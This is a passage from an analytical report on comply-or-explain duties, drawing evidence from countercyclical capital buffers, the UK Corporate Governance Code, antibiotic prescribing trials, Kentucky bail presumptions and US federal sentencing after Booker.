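Edge and Liang looked at a different kind of comply-or-explain duty, in which one public body has to answer to another. Since the financial crisis, many countries have set up financial stability committees that bring together the central bank, other regulators and usually the finance ministry. Of the 58 countries they studied, 12 had such a committee before the crisis and 47 had one by 2017.

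Edge and Liang grouped the committees by whether they had a basis in law, a chair, a voting procedure and tools to act. Thirteen had all four. Only two of these, in Britain and France, could set the buffer themselves. The other 11 had weaker tools, such as recommendations that the responsible regulator must either follow or give reasons for rejecting. The 13 weakest committees were mostly informal, and few of them voted.

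The study then used data from 54 countries between 2015 and 2019 to estimate how likely a country was to have a buffer above zero. With other conditions at their average, the probability was 21% for countries with the strongest committees, 7% for those with the weakest and 15% for the rest. Countries with strong committees also responded more to credit growth. When credit growth was one standard deviation above average for two years, the probability rose from 21% to 50% with a strong committee and from 7% to 18% with a weak one.

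These figures do not isolate the effect of having to explain, because the strongest committees also had better procedures. When Britain and France were excluded, the probability for the strong group was still 18%, but the estimate fell just short of conventional statistical significance. A strong committee with two agencies had a 50% probability of using the buffer, compared with 12% for one with five, presumably because larger groups find it harder to agree.

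The power to decide seems to matter more than the power to demand reasons. The probability was 45% to 50% where a committee or finance ministry set the buffer, or a committee gave formal advice on it, and 13% to 18% where a central bank or separate regulator was in charge. Edge and Liang suggest that a body new to setting capital requirements has to build a process for assessing risks to the whole system, while an existing regulator tends to keep focusing on individual banks.

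Countries that suffered badly in the last crisis may have both created stronger committees and been readier to use the buffer. Edge and Liang controlled for the cost of each country's bank rescues, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. Only 14 countries had used the buffer by 2019, so the estimates depend heavily on a few decisions. The study also measures whether countries acted, not whether they were right to.

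### A flawed indicator or a weak duty

Authorities may have ignored the guide because it was wrong. A long boom raises the trend that the filter compares later credit with. In the British data, the trend rose from 110% of GDP in early 1999 to almost 150% by mid-2009. Once lending had fallen back after the crisis, credit could grow quickly for years and still be well below trend. In Döme and Sigmund's sample, the median gap was about −17 points. In Edge and Liang's study, countries that used the buffer even had a slightly lower average gap than countries that didn't (−7.9 against −6.3).

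Authorities on the whole used their discretion under these conditions to demand more capital than the formula did, so it was not simply an excuse for doing nothing. The average buffer in Döme and Sigmund's data was 0.30%, compared with an average guide of 0.16%. Edge and Liang found that recent credit growth helped to predict authorities' decisions but the credit gap did not. This looks more like authorities replacing a bad signal with a better one than ignoring the signals altogether. Wezel (2019), in *Conceptual Issues in Calibrating the Basel III Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, also argues that, for a sample of EU countries, the gap isn't always the best guide to covering unexpectedly large loan losses.

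Döme and Sigmund defend the guide by estimating what it would have achieved before 2008. They applied the formula to EU countries' credit data and multiplied the resulting buffers by banks' risk-weighted assets. By the end of 2006, banks would have needed about €287 billion of additional capital. EU governments spent around €240 billion on supporting financial institutions between 2007 and 2017, so the extra capital might have spared taxpayers much of that expense.

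The €287 billion is an upper bound. It assumes that banks would have added the full buffer to the capital they already held, and that the requirement would not have slowed their lending. It also leaves out the notice period. Banks with a full year to comply would not have needed the end-2006 amount until the end of 2007, when the crisis had already begun. The end-2005 figure is €235 billion. The capital also might not have been where it was needed, since the guide was at zero in Germany, and capital in Spanish banks would not have covered German losses. Most importantly, the Basel Committee chose its thresholds partly because they fitted this crisis, so the exercise can't show how well the guide would predict a new one.

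The argument that the duty was too weak depends on what authorities did when the guide was positive, because that is when they had to justify inaction. The guide was rarely positive; it was zero in at least three quarters of Döme and Sigmund's observations, though its maximum of 2.5% and average of 0.16% imply that it was positive in at least 6%. Most of the data therefore show what authorities did when the guide was zero. The guide's near-zero effect reflects both authorities that acted when it was zero and authorities that did nothing when it was positive, and only the latter could be inaction bias.

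Even so, if the benchmark had real influence, buffers should have risen when it rose, and on average they did not. This may be because departures were so easy to explain. The Committee and the ESRB had both warned that the gap could mislead, so an authority could cite the warning whether a particular alarm was true or false. The warning was respectable and accurate in general, so any authority could use it as boilerplate, and a bad excuse was as easy to give as a good explanation.

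The published studies focus much more on the buffers that authorities chose than on the reasons they gave. In *The countercyclical capital buffer*, Arbatli-Saxegaard and Muneer (2020) compared how countries communicate and found that those using the buffer more actively disclosed more about it. This is consistent with openness encouraging action, but authorities that act may simply have more to explain. Döme and Sigmund propose a systematic analysis of the official announcements, which could show whether authorities that ignored a positive guide gave specific evidence or a standard warning about the gap.

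The evidence so far supports both explanations in part. Authorities had good reason to distrust the gap after 2008, and many of them used their freedom to build larger buffers than it suggested. But the duty to explain did not bind them to the guide, and it might not have done so even with a better indicator. The Committee had told authorities that the benchmark need not dominate their decisions, and the ESRB had no penalty for poor explanations.

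### A buffer for normal times

The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a different weakness, because the shock did not come from a credit boom and even a perfect measure of excess credit would have given no warning. In March 2020 almost all European authorities cut their buffers or cancelled planned increases, but many had little to release. According to ECB (2019), the buffer had been zero until February 2019 in every euro area country except Slovakia and Lithuania. Germany announced a 0.25% buffer in the second quarter of 2019 and withdrew it in March 2020, before banks had to hold it.

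Many authorities have since adopted a positive neutral buffer, which banks hold when risks are neither low nor high. Britain planned a 1% buffer for normal conditions as early as 2016, and the Czech Republic, Sweden, Norway and Iceland were also early adopters. By January 2025, 17 countries in the European Economic Area had adopted the approach, according to ESRB (2025), a joint announcement with the European Central Bank (ECB). Spain set its neutral rate at 1%, with half due by October 2025 and the rest by October 2026 (Funcas, 2024).

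Authorities gave three main reasons for the change. They are often unsure how much risk is building up, so they want some capital in place early. Banks can add capital more cheaply if they do it gradually. And a larger releasable buffer helps with big shocks of any kind, including those that don't start with credit. The Basel Committee added in a 2024 report, summarised by Döme and Sigmund, that banks hesitate to draw on their capital in a crisis because they fear the reaction of supervisors and markets. When the authority formally releases a buffer, banks can use that capital without falling below a requirement.

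A positive neutral buffer reduces the damage from inaction bias because banks hold some extra capital even if the authority does nothing. Under the original design, delay during a boom leaves them with none. With a neutral rate of 1%, an authority that misses the alarm completely leaves banks 1.5 points short of the usual 2.5% maximum, instead of 2.5 points short. The authority still has to act to release the buffer, but in a crisis banks and borrowers are likely to press it to do so quickly.

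The drawback of a standing buffer is that banks hold the capital even in years when nothing goes wrong. Economists disagree about how much this matters. Some find that higher requirements reduce lending, while others argue that better-capitalised banks are safer and that banks exaggerate the cost. Like insurance, a standing buffer is worth having if this drawback is small compared with the damage from a late response. The approach also requires a precaution that authorities can keep in place for years and withdraw at short notice.

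The ESRB and the ECB suggested in their joint report that EU law could make the credit gap less prominent, so that authorities can use the countercyclical buffer more flexibly. The ECB (2025) went further and proposed merging this buffer with the systemic risk buffer, which covers other threats to the financial system, into a single releasable buffer. It repeated the proposal in April 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB publishes Eurosystem response to the EU Commission's targeted consultation* (2026).

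The neutral rate solves only part of the original problem. Most countries do not expect it to make the buffer higher at the peak of a boom, so an authority that holds 1% in normal times still has to recognise a boom and decide when to move towards the peak. If lawmakers play down the credit gap without replacing it with another benchmark, authorities will have more discretion over that decision than they do now.

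## The UK Corporate Governance Code

Since 1992, the UK Corporate Governance Code has set standards for the boards of companies listed in London, such as how long a chair should serve. It uses the original comply-or-explain duty, which many other countries have copied. The Code relies on shareholders, who are a more powerful audience than the ESRB's General Board because they can vote directors out. British companies have often complied, but the regulator that writes the Code has repeatedly found poor explanations and departures that companies did not admit to.

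### From the Cadbury Report to the 2024 Code

In 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession set up a committee under the businessman Sir Adrian Cadbury. Several large companies had collapsed soon after publishing accounts that gave little sign of trouble. The Cadbury Report (1992) set out a short code of good practice for boards. It recommended that the stock exchange require each listed company to say whether it followed the code and to give reasons for any departure. The committee preferred this to a statute because it thought a statute would set a minimum standard, which boards would be more likely to obey in letter than in spirit.

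Later committees added standards on matters such as directors' pay, and the FRC took over revising the Code. The 2024 edition made few changes to the 2018 one, according to White & Case's *Comparison of 2018 UK Corporate Governance Code and 2024 UK Corporate Governance* (2024). Under the new edition, companies should report on the results of board decisions, and boards should declare whether their most important internal controls work. The 2024 Code applies to financial years starting in 2025 or later, except for the declaration, which applies to those starting in 2026 or later.

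### What is compulsory and what is optional

The compulsory part is a listing rule made by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial markets. *UKLR 6.6 Annual financial report* requires a company to state each year whether it complied with all relevant provisions of the Code throughout the period. If it did not, it must name the provisions it departed from, say how long any continuing departure lasted and give its reasons. A company that leaves out its reasons breaks the rule, but the rule sets no standard for how good the reasons must be.

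Companies must apply the Code's broad principles and describe how they have done so, but they may depart from its more detailed provisions if they explain why. The FRC also publishes guidance, which is optional, although the Chartered Governance Institute, a professional body, has heard of investors treating it as part of the Code.

Shareholders judge the explanations. The FRC's online guide to the Code, *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), says investors should decide whether an explanation is satisfactory and hold directors to account if it is weak. The FRC reads a sample of 100 annual reports each year and publishes general findings, but leaves investors to judge individual companies. Auditors have a small role. The listing rule requires them to review what a company says about whistleblowing, its audit committee and its internal controls, but not what it says about its chair or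 shareholder votes, the subjects of two provisions with numerical thresholds.

### The nine-year limit for chairs

Under the Code's principles, no individual or small group should dominate a board's decisions. The chair leads the board and should make sure it challenges the chief executive, which is harder after the two have worked together for many years. Under Provision 19, a chair should therefore not stay beyond nine years.

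The nine-year limit runs from the date the person joins the board, even if they become chair much later. Suppose a company whose financial year ends in December appoints a director in March 2017 and makes her chair in March 2022. She reaches the limit in March 2026, after only four years as chair. The company may keep her as chair, but its annual report for 2026 must then explain why.

The provision allows an extension "for a limited time", particularly for chairs who were already on the board, to help with succession planning and diversity. This could suggest that a short extension counts as compliance. The FRC's *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2021) supports such extensions but says companies must still report them as departures.

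A date is a good basis for a threshold because outsiders can check it and nobody can manipulate it, but it is only a rough guide to independence. A chair may still be challenging the chief executive after ten years, in which case the company's explanation is supposed to show that the threshold raised a false alarm. Another chair may have stopped after three years. The Code has other tests of independence for this case, but most concern formal ties, such as past employment or family connections, and would not reveal that a chair had grown too deferential.

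The explanation may also come late. The company in the example would publish its 2026 report in early 2027, about a year after the chair passed the limit and probably longer after the board decided to keep her. By then, as in the accountability experiments, the directors would have a position to defend. Provision 9 handles timing better. It says that a chief executive should not go on to chair the same company, and that a board wanting to make an exception should consult major shareholders before the appointment and publish its reasons at the time of the appointment.

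### When a fifth of the votes go against the board

Provision 4 applies when at least 20% of votes go against the board's recommendation on a resolution. The 2016 edition of the Code had left boards to decide for themselves what counted as a significant vote against them. Under the current wording, the company should do three things:

- say, when it announces the result, how it will consult shareholders to find out why they voted as they did
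- publish an update within six months of the meeting on what it heard and what it has done
- give a final summary in the next annual report of how this affected the board's decisions

If 22% of votes go against a pay report on 7 May, the report still passes, but the update is due by 7 November. The provision also covers resolutions that shareholders propose. If the board recommends rejecting one and 25% vote for it, the resolution fails, but the board still has to respond. The threshold therefore gives a minority the right to an answer without giving it a veto. The indicator is unusual because shareholders, the audience for the explanations, control it. If enough of them find an explanation weak and vote against the board, the board has to explain itself again.

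Between 2017 and 2025, a public register listed the companies that had crossed this threshold. The Investment Association, which represents investment managers, launched it as part of a set of government reforms. It covered companies in the FTSE All-Share, a broad index of the London market, and linked to their public statements. In the register's first year, 55% of the companies on it publicly acknowledged the dissent and said how they would respond. By the third year more than 80% did, according to the Investment Association's *Shareholder dissent hits a quarter of FTSE All Share companies in 2019*. The register may have helped, but the 20% threshold entered the Code during the same period, so their effects are hard to separate.

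The government then asked for the register to be discontinued. According to IPE, a publication for pension investors, the minister responsible, Blair McDougall, said this would remove duplication with the Code. The Investment Association said in its *Comment on the discontinuation of the Public Register* (2025) that the register had achieved its purpose and would no longer be updated. Companies still have to respond under Provision 4, as the share registrar Equiniti pointed out in *The Public Register Is Gone; Shareholder Dissent Remains* (2026).

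The register also listed companies that had withdrawn a resolution before their annual meeting, according to IAS Plus' *The Investment Association launches a public register of listed companies* (2017). Provision 4 does not cover withdrawals, because it applies only to votes that shareholders have cast. A board that expects 30% of votes to go against a resolution can withdraw it without having to explain itself under this provision, and there is no longer a central list of withdrawals. Anyone who wants to compare companies' responses now has to collect them one at a time.

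### How good the explanations have been

In an early study, *Corporate governance in the UK*, Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud (2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance with the code rose over the period, but companies that departed from it often gave only a standard explanation, and some gave none.

*Comply or Explain* (MacNeil and Li, 2006) suggests why companies could get away with this. It found that investors' tolerance of departures was linked to share-price performance, and investors seemed to use good returns as a substitute for judging companies' reasons. Good returns are a poor test because profits can rise for years after a board stops challenging its chief executive, and investors would be most forgiving during those years, before a bad decision exposes the problem.

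In a random sample of 100 companies in 2020, the FRC found 74 departures from the Code and only four explanations that it considered high quality. Sixteen companies reported departing from Provision 9, in most cases presumably because the chair was not independent when appointed, and none of them explained it satisfactorily. One board said only that its non-executive directors had determined that the chair continued to lead effectively, an explanation that almost any company could give.

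Some companies gave no explanation because they did not admit to a departure. Several claimed full compliance although the FRC could see from their reports that they had departed from a provision. One company did not acknowledge a departure from the nine-year limit although its chair had been on the board for more than 20 years. The FRC was still describing undisclosed departures in its March 2026 guidance.

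The number of companies that disclose a departure from the Code has changed a great deal since 2022. The figures up to 2025 come from the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025), and the latest figure comes from its *Value of UK Corporate Governance Code flexibility highlighted in latest reporting review* (2026), which announced the first review under the 2024 Code.

| Year of review | Companies disclosing a departure, out of 100 |
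|---|---|
| 2022 | 73 |
| 2023 | 63 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 25 |
| 2026 | 39 |

Pensions probably account for much of the fall. The 2018 Code said executives' pension contributions should be in line with those of the workforce, and most companies in the 2020 sample had not achieved this for all their directors. By 2025 only three companies reported a departure from that provision. This is the clearest sign in the reviews that the Code changed companies' behaviour. Having to explain a generous pension every year may have pushed boards to cut it. But the FRC had expected existing contracts to delay compliance, so some of the change may have come from old contracts ending.

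The rise in 2026 is harder to interpret. If the true rate had not changed, two random samples of 100 would differ by 14 or more only about one time in thirty, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the Code had changed, and the 2026 review looked separately at small companies for the first time and found that they departed from it slightly more often. The FRC presents the rise as companies using the Code's flexibility, but a count of disclosed departures cannot distinguish this from worse governance or from companies becoming more honest about departures they would once have hidden.

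The quality of explanations matters more than their number, and it has improved unevenly. FM magazine's *UK FRC* reports that the 2023 review still found unexplained departures and boilerplate. In November 2025 the FRC (2025) said that companies were increasingly giving clear and specific explanations. A year later it found good examples but said that quality was inconsistent and needed to improve.

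Even a specific explanation may defend a poor decision. Under the Code, boards should have an outside reviewer assess their performance at least every three years, and eight companies in the 2025 sample reported departing from this. The FRC criticised one company for saying little more than that an anonymous internal questionnaire was enough. It presented another company's explanation as a more robust example. That company's outside review had been due in 2021, but the company explained that its board had changed so much that each year the nomination committee judged a review to be of limited benefit. The board had used internal reviews instead and would decide on a method for 2025 during that year. This explanation is much more informative, but it describes a board that kept putting off outside scrutiny and had still not committed to a date, which is consistent with inaction bias. A shareholder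 could at least see the pattern and ask about it.

### Claiming full compliance to avoid suspicion

In March 2026 the FRC described the opposite problem, that companies, investors and their advisers had come to regard any departure from the Code with suspicion (FRC, 2026). Companies therefore declare full compliance even when another arrangement would serve shareholders better, and fill their reports with boilerplate that reveals little about how the board works. In terms of the earlier model, giving a good explanation has become so burdensome that companies comply even when the alarm is false.

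A company can also claim to comply when it doesn't, and the Code makes this fairly safe. Disclosing a departure draws attention to it and may lose the company votes. If the company says nothing, someone may catch it by comparing its statement with the rest of its report, but its auditors don't have to do this for most provisions, and the FRC reads only 100 reports a year. An audience that punishes every departure may therefore get less honest reports as well as less sensible boards.

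The FRC doesn't say how common the suspicion is, and investors do not always act on it. The proxy adviser Glass Lewis, which recommends how investors should vote, looked at a different standard, a target of 40% women on boards, in its *United Kingdom Proxy Season Review 2026* (2026). About 80 companies, a third of the FTSE 250, had missed the target, but Glass Lewis's standard policy led to only 18 recommendations to vote against. The review also suggests that explanations can matter, since inadequate responses to shareholders' earlier concerns were among the reasons for the largest votes against pay reports, although shareholders did not defeat any of the reports.

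The tolerant investors described by MacNeil and Li and the suspicious ones described by the FRC may have the same problem. Reading an explanation properly takes time and some knowledge of the company, and both groups used a quicker method. The tolerant investors looked at the share price, and the suspicious ones checked whether the company had complied with every provision. A better explanation would have made little difference to either group.

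The FRC's answer is to persuade readers to behave differently. Its *Improving the quality of ‘comply or explain’ reporting* (2026) asks investors and advisers to leave room in their voting policies for departures that a company explains well. It also gives companies five criteria for an explanation. A company should:

- set out the background
- give a convincing rationale
- consider the risks and how to reduce them
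- say whether and when it intends to comply
- make the explanation understandable and persuasive

The 2021 version had much the same list, but companies were expected to address every item. The new version describes the list as a helpful checklist and lets companies decide how far each item applies. This gives companies less reason to pad their explanations but makes it easier to omit awkward details. A company that wants to keep its chair indefinitely has the most to gain from saying little about risks and timescales.

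### Who should judge the explanations

Andrew Keay (2014), in *Comply or explain in corporate governance codes*, argued for greater regulatory oversight because shareholders had done little to monitor explanations. Shareholders have a financial reason for this neglect. Suppose a fund owns 0.5% of a company worth £1 billion, and challenging a weak explanation would raise the company's value by 0.1%, or £1 million. The fund's share of the gain would be £5,000. If the work takes £20,000 of staff time, the fund loses money by doing it, even though shareholders as a group would gain. A regulator could do the work once for all of them.

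Defenders of flexibility reply that a regulator with the power to reject explanations would turn the provisions into rules. Boards would write their explanations for the regulator, and complying would be safest whether or not it suited the company. The regulator would also have less at stake than investors, who lose money if a company is badly run. Mark Babington, an executive director of the FRC, said in 2025 that a clear explanation was "just as valid as compliance". Companies might find that hard to believe if the FRC could overrule them.

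The Code's record gives both sides some support. Shareholders have had the power to punish bad explanations for more than thirty years, yet the FRC found only four good ones among 74. Box-ticking, which defenders fear a regulator would cause, has also appeared with investors as the judges. The FRC blames investors and their advisers for part of that problem, which weakens the case for making them the only judges.

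Part of the disagreement disappears if checking that a statement is true and complete is kept separate from judging whether the company chose well. For example, a regulator could check from the record whether each company's chair has been on the board for more than nine years, and insist on a correction, without taking a view on whether the chair should stay. The European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance raised a somewhat stronger option, in which monitoring bodies would check that explanations were informative but leave the merits of the decision to the company and its shareholders. The EU's AI Act goes further and now lets the Commission reject the reasons that some AI developers give.

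Checking for truth and completeness would deal with false claims of compliance, the hardest failure to defend. It would do less to reduce boilerplate, because a stock explanation can be both true and complete. It might also increase suspicion at first, since more departures from the Code would come to light, so investors would still have to learn to read the reasons for them.

The British government is not moving towards closer supervision. In 2026 it scrapped its planned Audit and Corporate Governance Reform Bill and said it would concentrate on simplifying company reports, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Corporate Governance Update Spring 2026* (2026). Shorter reports might help investors find the explanations that matter, but shareholders still decide whether those explanations are good enough.

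## Doctors and judges who must justify departing from a default

Research on doctors and judges isolates the effect of having to explain better than the British figures on executives' pensions do. In an American trial, researchers randomly chose which doctors had to give reasons. In Kentucky, a new presumption applied to some defendants but not to others with almost the same risk score. Federal courts often assign cases to judges at random, so researchers could measure how much more judges' decisions differed once binding rules became advisory. The duty to explain worked best on doctors, who mostly accepted the default already and lost little by following it.

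### Antibiotics that doctors had to justify

Antibiotics don't work against viruses, which cause colds, flu and most bronchitis. Doctors often prescribe them for these illnesses anyway, partly because patients expect it, and this helps resistant bacteria spread. Refusing a patient is immediately awkward, while resistance harms other people later, so doctors face a small version of inaction bias.

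Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested three remedies in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*. Their trial covered 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles, all of whom received training on the prescribing guidelines. The researchers then randomly assigned each practice to use one or more of these measures, or none, for 18 months:

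- **Justification:** a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to type a reason, which would appear in the patient's record.
- **Suggested alternatives:** the software offered other treatments.
- **Peer comparison:** a monthly email compared the clinician's rate of unnecessary prescriptions with those of the best performers.

A clinician who cancelled the prescription didn't need to give a reason. One who went ahead with it could leave the reason blank, but the record would then state that they had given no justification. This made the omission visible, unlike an undisclosed departure from the UK Code.

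The table gives the estimated share of visits that ended in an unnecessary prescription.

| Practices | At the start (%) | After 18 months (%) | Extra fall compared with controls (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1 | 13.1 | – | – |
| Justification | 23.2 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 2.9 to 9.1 |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1 | 6.1 | 5.0 | −0.1 to 7.8 |
| Peer comparison | 19.9 | 3.7 | 5.2 | 1.6 to 6.9 |

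Prescribing fell by 11 points even in the control practices. The training, a general trend towards fewer antibiotics and the knowledge that researchers were watching could all have contributed. A researcher who compared only prescribing before and after would have attributed the full 18-point fall to the justification prompt, more than twice its estimated effect.

The prompt may have worked because clinicians imagined a colleague reading a weak reason, or only because typing is a nuisance. If the nuisance was enough, the prompt acted like the flat charge in the earlier model, which works even if nobody reads the reasons. The suggested alternatives also interrupted clinicians but didn't require them to give a reason, and their effect was not statistically significant. This suggests that having to give a reason mattered, but the two confidence intervals overlap too much to confirm it.

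An earlier pilot of the same three measures, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found no significant effect from the justification prompt. Unnecessary prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% across all the groups, which made the effect of any one measure hard to detect. The pilot was also too small to give a precise estimate. *The effectiveness of behavioral economics-informed interventions on physician behavioral change*, a review of such experiments, gives the prompt's odds ratio in the pilot as 0.98, where 1 means no effect, with an interval from 0.42 to 2.29, so the prompt could have halved the odds of a prescription or doubled them.

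Clinicians might also have avoided the prompt by recording a diagnosis that justifies antibiotics, such as a bacterial sinus infection. Relabelling would lower the prescribing rate for viral infections without reducing total prescriptions. But prescribing for all respiratory infections fell from 38.7% to 24.2% in the pilot, so relabelling cannot explain most of the pilot's improvement.

### After the prompts stopped

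Linder and colleagues followed the clinicians for a year after the main trial ended. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, a report by the infectious disease news service CIDRAP, gives the results. They come from a different statistical model, so the starting rates differ slightly from those at the end of the trial. Unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the justification practices and continued to fall in the control practices, from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from 8.1 percentage points to 1.6 and was no longer statistically significant.

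The effect of peer comparison lasted longer. The rate in those practices rose only from 4.8% to 6.3%, still significantly below the rate in the control practices. Linder and colleagues suggest that clinicians quickly notice when a prompt disappears but may take longer to notice that emails have stopped. The emails may also have led clinicians to see themselves as careful prescribers.

A larger study is less encouraging about peer comparison. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* covers about 261,000 visits to 29 practices that had combined training with feedback on how colleagues prescribed. The antibiotic prescribing rate fell from 35.2% to 23.0% during the programme but averaged 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback stopped, which undid almost half the improvement. The study had no control group, so other changes may have contributed to both the fall and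 the rebound.

Linder advised keeping the measures permanently because they cost little, according to USC Price School's *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work*. The justification prompt seems to have changed what doctors did while it was on the screen without changing their habits much.

### Kentucky's presumption of release

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what terms. Under money bail, defendants who can't post the required sum stay in jail. Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. From March 2011, a score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit another offence.

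Judges could ignore the tool until June 2011, when a new law, House Bill 463, made it part of every bail decision. The law set a presumption of release without money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could still override the presumption but had to give a reason, as *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?* explains.

Megan Stevenson (2018) examined more than a million criminal cases in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* and found that the law changed the kind of bail judges set but only slightly increased releases. Missed court dates and offences before trial also increased somewhat. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), a progressive legal organisation, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, but would have risen by 37 if judges had followed every recommendation.

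By early 2016, more than half of even this small initial improvement had disappeared, according to The Intercept (2020). The doctors relapsed after the researchers removed the prompt, but Kentucky's judges went back to their old habits while the law still required them to give reasons. The decline took nearly five years, so an 18-month trial could easily miss one like it.

Some judges followed most recommendations, and others followed very few. Judges were also more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail for Black defendants than for white ones. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read the moderate label as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black defendants. The reason stated in a single case would not reveal this pattern, because each override might look defensible on its own.

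Albright (2023) asked whether the recommendation mattered separately from the score. Judges had the same information about risk before and after June 2011, but the law added a recommendation of no money bail for scores below 14, so Albright could compare how decisions changed on either side of the cut-off. If, for example, the share of defendants released without money bail had risen by 12 percentage points at a score of 13 and by 2 at a score of 14, the recommendation would account for about 10 percentage points, because anything else that changed in 2011 should have affected both groups.

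Adding a recommendation to an unchanged risk score made judges more lenient in lower-risk cases, even though it gave them no new information about risk. Albright attributes this to blame. When a judge releases someone who then commits a violent crime, everyone can see the mistake, but few people notice when a judge jails someone who would have caused no trouble. A judge who followed the official recommendation can share the blame for a bad release.

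Albright's explanation adds to the earlier model because a presumption can make action less burdensome as well as making inaction more burdensome. Suppose this cover reduced the loss from acting in the worked example from 6 to 4. The loss from ignoring a true alarm would still be 5, so the decision-maker would act on true alarms and ignore false ones, even if nobody read the decision-maker's explanations.

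Albright's and Stevenson's results are compatible because the two studies measured different things. Albright looked at whether judges set money bail near the cut-off from 2011 to 2013. Stevenson looked at how many people left jail and followed the effect for longer. Some defendants with money bail pay it and go home, so changing the type of bail need not release many more people.

Kentucky has also tried an automatic trigger. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright 2025) studied a programme that released people arrested for low-level offences without a judge having to decide. It cut the total hours they spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while rearrests before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. The results show that an automatic rule can substantially reduce detention when it removes both the judge's decision and the blame for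 it, but they don't show that automatic release would work as well for everyone, because these defendants were easier to release than those who went before a judge.

### Federal sentencing after Booker

For federal crimes, the U.S. Sentencing Commission publishes guidelines that combine the seriousness of the offence with the defendant's criminal record to give a range of prison terms, such as 33 to 41 months. The guidelines took effect in 1987 and were binding at first. A judge could depart from the range only because of a circumstance the Commission had not adequately considered, and the courts made departures very hard to justify, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Sentencing in a Post-Booker World*.

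In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding federal sentencing guidelines violated the right to a jury trial, because judges could raise sentences using facts no jury had found. The Court made the guidelines advisory. Judges must still calculate the range and explain any sentence outside it, and either side can appeal. In 2007 the Court told appeal judges to defer to the sentencing judge's reasons, which weakened appeals as a check.

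The change lets researchers see what happens when an almost automatic rule becomes guided discretion with a duty to explain. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2006 report on *Booker* gives the table's early figures, and its *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* gives those from 2016 onwards.

| Period | Sentences within the range (%) |
|---|---|
| Late 2003 to mid-2004, with binding guidelines | about 72 |
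| First year after *Booker* | about 62 |
| Fiscal year 2016 | 48.6 |
| Fiscal year 2022 | 41.9 |
| Fiscal year 2025 | 51.5 |

The Commission has changed its methods and warns that figures from 2018 onwards are not always comparable with earlier ones. Still, the share fell by about 10 percentage points soon after the ruling and by another 20 over the next 17 years, so the old range continued to influence judges long after it stopped binding them.

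The rise since 2022 may have little to do with changes in how judges sentence. Immigration cases made up 38% of the total in 2025, and 70% of them ended in a sentence within the range, compared with 40% of all other cases. More immigration prosecutions would raise the national figure even if no judge changed their approach.

Not every sentence outside the range reflects a judge's independent decision. In 2025, prosecutors requested or agreed to a sentence below the range in about 25% of all cases, often because the defendant had helped an investigation or pleaded guilty quickly. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's support in about 19% of cases and above it in about 5%.

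Some judges seem to prefer sentencing at the bottom of the range to departing from it. In 2025, 31% of the within-range sentences the Commission analysed were exactly at the minimum, as were 57% of those for drug trafficking. If the range had no influence, few sentences would be exactly at its minimum. The duty to explain may be part of the reason, although in some drug cases a mandatory minimum set by Congress also fixes the bottom of the range.

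### Differences between judges

The guidelines were meant to stop a sentence from depending on which judge heard the case. *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang, 2014) linked almost 400,000 defendants to their judges to test whether *Booker* undid this. Random assignment gives the judges in a courthouse a similar mix of cases over time, so a lasting difference in their average sentences comes from the judges themselves.

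Yang found that these differences had doubled since the guidelines became advisory. Before *Booker*, a judge one standard deviation harsher than average added about three months to a sentence, and this later rose to about six months. Judges appointed after *Booker* also seemed less anchored to the guidelines than those who had worked under them when they were binding. Some of the loyalty to the range in the early years may therefore have been habit.

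The differences between places are also large. In 2025, judges in the Southern District of Georgia kept 75% of sentences within the range, compared with 35% in the Northern District. These courts handle different mixes of cases, so their figures are weaker evidence than Yang's.

More variation is not necessarily bad. Baron-Evans and Stith defend the advisory system, arguing that the Commission left many guidelines unexplained and that disparities also existed when the guidelines were binding. A judge who departs from a guideline that is too harsh improves the sentence, but also increases the difference from colleagues who follow it. The Commission can also learn from the judge's reasons what to fix. For years the guidelines treated a gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that judges could depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with this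 ratio. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 in 2010.

The reasons would be more useful for this purpose if they were more specific. Courts often give the same reasons for longer sentences as for shorter ones, which makes those reasons close to boilerplate. In 2025 courts cited "the history and characteristics of the defendant" 11,973 times to explain 17,687 sentences below the range, and 1,836 times to explain 2,890 sentences above it. The seriousness of the offence and the need for deterrence were also among the most common reasons in both directions. These phrases come from the sentencing statute, and judges may say much more in court than on the form.

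When judges sentenced outside the range, they also moved towards the option that required less procedure. They could use a "departure" under the guidelines or a "variance" based on the wider statute. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that only a departure required advance notice to the parties, which encouraged the shift to variances, according to the National Law Review. Between 2016 and 2025 variances rose from 25.5% to 31.2% of sentences, while downward departures for reasons other than cooperation or a fast-track plea fell from 5.3% to 2.7%. The Commission has since simplified the process to two steps, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* (2026).

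### Readers, repetition and trust in the default

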